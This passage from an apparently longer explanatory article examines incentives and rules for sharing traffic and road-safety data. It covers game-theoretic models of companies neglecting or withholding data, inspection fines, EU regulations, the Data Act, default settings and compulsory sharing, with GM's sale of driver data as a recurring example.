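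With three companies, there may be no stable arrangement for sharing data. Wang and colleagues give an example with invented payoffs in which companies A, B and C join and withdraw in a cycle. If C shares alone, A gains by joining. C then does better by withdrawing, after which B gains by joining. A withdraws, C returns, B withdraws, and C is sharing alone again. A city that relied on voluntary sharing in such a market might get data from different companies each month.

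This model includes only the company's own privacy losses, so customers' privacy matters only as far as the company cares about it. As the GM case shows, a company may care very little while its customers don't know what it is doing. Companies can also be more protective of their data than the public interest justifies. Wang and colleagues cite private bus operators in Hong Kong that refused to share operational data with the government.

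### Inspections and fines

A company that has agreed to share can still save money by sending old or made-up data. Zhan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A Reliable Vertical Federated Learning Framework for Traffic State Estimation*, model this as a game between a mobility company and an authority. The company receives a payment for each period and chooses whether to send live data or neglect the job. The authority chooses whether to pay for an inspection. If it finds neglect, it fines the company and keeps the payment. In the equilibrium of a single round,

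chance of neglect = cost of inspection / (fine + payment)

chance of inspection = saving from neglect / (fine + payment)

In the paper's main simulations, the payment is $150, the fine is $250 and an inspection costs $300. An inspection that finds neglect recovers $400, the payment plus the fine, so the authority has no reason to inspect unless the company neglects its job at least 75 percent of the time. The company would therefore neglect its job 75 percent of the time. With the paper's other settings, neglect saves the company only about 60 cents a period, so the authority would inspect about once in 600 periods. Cheaper inspections would reduce neglect, and larger fines would reduce both neglect and inspections, but companies might refuse to take part if the fines were too high.

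Zhan and colleagues propose a surcharge for companies that the authority catches neglecting the job in two consecutive periods. In simulations where the probabilities of neglect and inspection started at 30 to 70 percent, both usually fell close to zero when the second fine was 11 times the first. With a larger surcharge, companies also stopped neglecting the job, but the authority often kept inspecting, partly because the fines had become so profitable.

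A company can avoid the surcharge for repeat offences by neglecting its job only every other period. The authority could close this loophole by keeping a longer record. The penalty could also hurt honest companies, because the inspection method might not be accurate enough to justify a second fine of $2,750, which is more than 18 periods' pay. The authority checks a company's data against a model it trains on a small set of drone images. The method gave negative scores to data that the researchers had partly replaced with old or random values, but also to data with enough added noise, which they used to represent companies with poorer data collection.

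This conflicts with the marketplace model, in which companies deliberately add noise to protect privacy. An authority that used both would have to tell the inspectors how much noise it had agreed to accept.

The same scoring method can help an authority choose its suppliers. Zhan and colleagues simulated six companies of varying quality on each of five road segments, using vehicle movements that drones recorded in Athens. Choosing the best-scoring company for each segment reduced the average error by 17 percent for traffic flow and 11 percent for traffic density, compared with choosing at random. Each company would run part of the forecasting model itself and send the authority only the results, not its raw data.

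### Companies that expect to stay

In the marketplace model, each company decides only once, but real companies deal with the same city for years. They also operate under their own names, so they can't escape a bad record by changing pseudonyms. Companies therefore meet the repeated-interaction condition more easily than a driver who is just passing through, provided the city can offer something they wouldn't want to lose. Wang and colleagues suggest exclusive benefits for companies that share data, but leave the design to later work.

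The threat of losing those benefits can be weaker against a large company. If one company supplies half of a city's traffic data, it knows that the city would damage its own forecasts by excluding it. A city with several smaller suppliers could exclude one with little harm. A company that plans to leave the city also has less to lose, like the commuter who is about to move away.

Carmakers' long relationships with their customers didn't stop GM from selling drivers' data. Drivers can punish a company only for conduct they know about, and the sales went on for years before the New York Times reported them in 2024. Independent audits could therefore do more to keep carmakers honest than the risk of losing customers.

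### Safety data in return for safety services

Data for Road Safety, the reciprocal arrangement that BMW describes, is a European partnership of carmakers, map companies and public authorities. Its members exchange data among themselves, for road safety only, so drivers take part through the data their manufacturer has already collected and don't receive a payment or a score.

Reciprocity works best between companies of similar size. Suppose three carmakers detect 60, 30 and 10 hazards a day, with no overlap. If they pool their reports, the largest gains 40 warnings a day, the middle one gains 70 and the smallest gains 90. The largest carmaker therefore has the weakest reason to join, although its reports would help the others most.

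A carmaker outside the partnership can also free ride on part of what its members provide. BMW gives its hazard data to outsiders too, and a public authority in the partnership will want to warn every driver, including those whose carmakers contribute nothing. But an outside carmaker can't so easily get the detailed data it would need to build its own service.

### Two kinds of legal duty

A 2013 EU regulation covers the eight types of hazard that the European Commission tracks. Road operators and companies that provide safety-related traffic information must share the relevant data they collect and, where possible, warn road users free of charge. The duty applies to the trans-European road network, so it does little for minor rural roads. The regulation appears to cover a carmaker that runs a hazard-warning service, but may not cover one that only stores wheel-slip readings.

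Despite the regulation and the partnership, the European Commission still finds access to privately held safety data limited. This suggests that a duty to share is hard to enforce when the authority can't see what a company has collected, though it doesn't show how much data would have been available without the regulation and partnership.

Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, the user of a connected product such as a car can get the data it generates and tell the manufacturer to pass them to another company. The manufacturer can use non-personal data from the car only under a contract with the user. For products that reach the market after September 12, 2026, manufacturers must also make the data directly accessible to users where this is relevant and technically feasible. Public bodies can demand data from companies only in cases of exceptional need, such as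 an emergency, so they cannot demand data for routine traffic management.

The Data Act thus gives part of the decision back to the driver, which brings back the free-rider problem. But a traffic service could offer drivers a payment or a privilege in exchange for their data, and would no longer need the manufacturer's goodwill to get it. The law is too new to know how many drivers will use this right to help improve traffic.

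### Default settings

A default setting applies when a driver does nothing. It requires no payment or reputation score, and it can bring in far more people than either. GM's programme had more than 10 million drivers, while Tampa's toll rebate brought in about 1,000. But this comparison exaggerates the power of defaults. If the states' allegations are true, many of GM's customers never saw the setting, and the app misled some of those who checked it.

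A default is easier to defend when drivers can see it, understand it and change it without losing anything else. GM's sign-up didn't meet the last condition because it tied Smart Driver to OnStar, which drivers might want in case of a crash. A road authority could ask carmakers to turn hazard reports on by default and leave continuous location data off, with a separate setting for each.

| Arrangement | What it requires | Whom it covers | Data so far |
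|---|---|---|---|
| **Data for Road Safety** | Members share safety data and receive safety services | Carmakers, map companies and authorities that join | Authorities' access to private safety data still limited |
| **2013 EU regulation** | Sharing data on eight hazards and, where possible, free warnings | Road operators and information providers on the main network | Same finding |
| **Data Act** | Giving users their data and passing them on at the user's request | Makers of connected products and companies that hold their data | Too early to judge |
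| **Sharing by default** | Nothing, unless the driver changes the setting | Every driver who leaves it on | More than 10 million drivers at GM, many allegedly without real consent |

### Overriding the driver's choice

The main argument for compulsory sharing is that it can leave everyone better off without rewards, as in the example of the 1,000 regular road users. It also avoids the bias that arises when fast or frequent drivers don't share their data. Bitkom's German survey found that compulsory sharing can be popular, at least when the data is anonymised.

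The argument is weaker when some people lose much more than others. Suppose better traffic information is worth €5 a month to each of 1,000 drivers. Tracking makes 900 of them lose the equivalent of €1 each, but the other 100 lose the equivalent of €50 each, perhaps because they have a stalker or a job that requires secrecy. Compulsory sharing then brings €5,000 in benefits and €5,900 in losses. If the 100 can opt out and the information is almost as good without their data, the benefits stay close to €5,000 and the losses fall to €900.

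This is usually the case for speeds and queues on busy roads, where data from a few percent of cars may be enough. A ban on opting out would also be risky if a later government or a new owner of the data used them for other purposes. GM kept Californians' data long after it had used them to run OnStar, and then sold them.

Automatic hazard reports are a better candidate for a mandate, because they reveal little about the driver and every additional car matters on a quiet road. A law could require carmakers to send these reports to road authorities, ban any other use of them and require their deletion once the hazard is gone. Inspectors could check compliance by driving a car over a wet track and seeing whether the report arrives, but no such test exists for hazards that only a driver notices.
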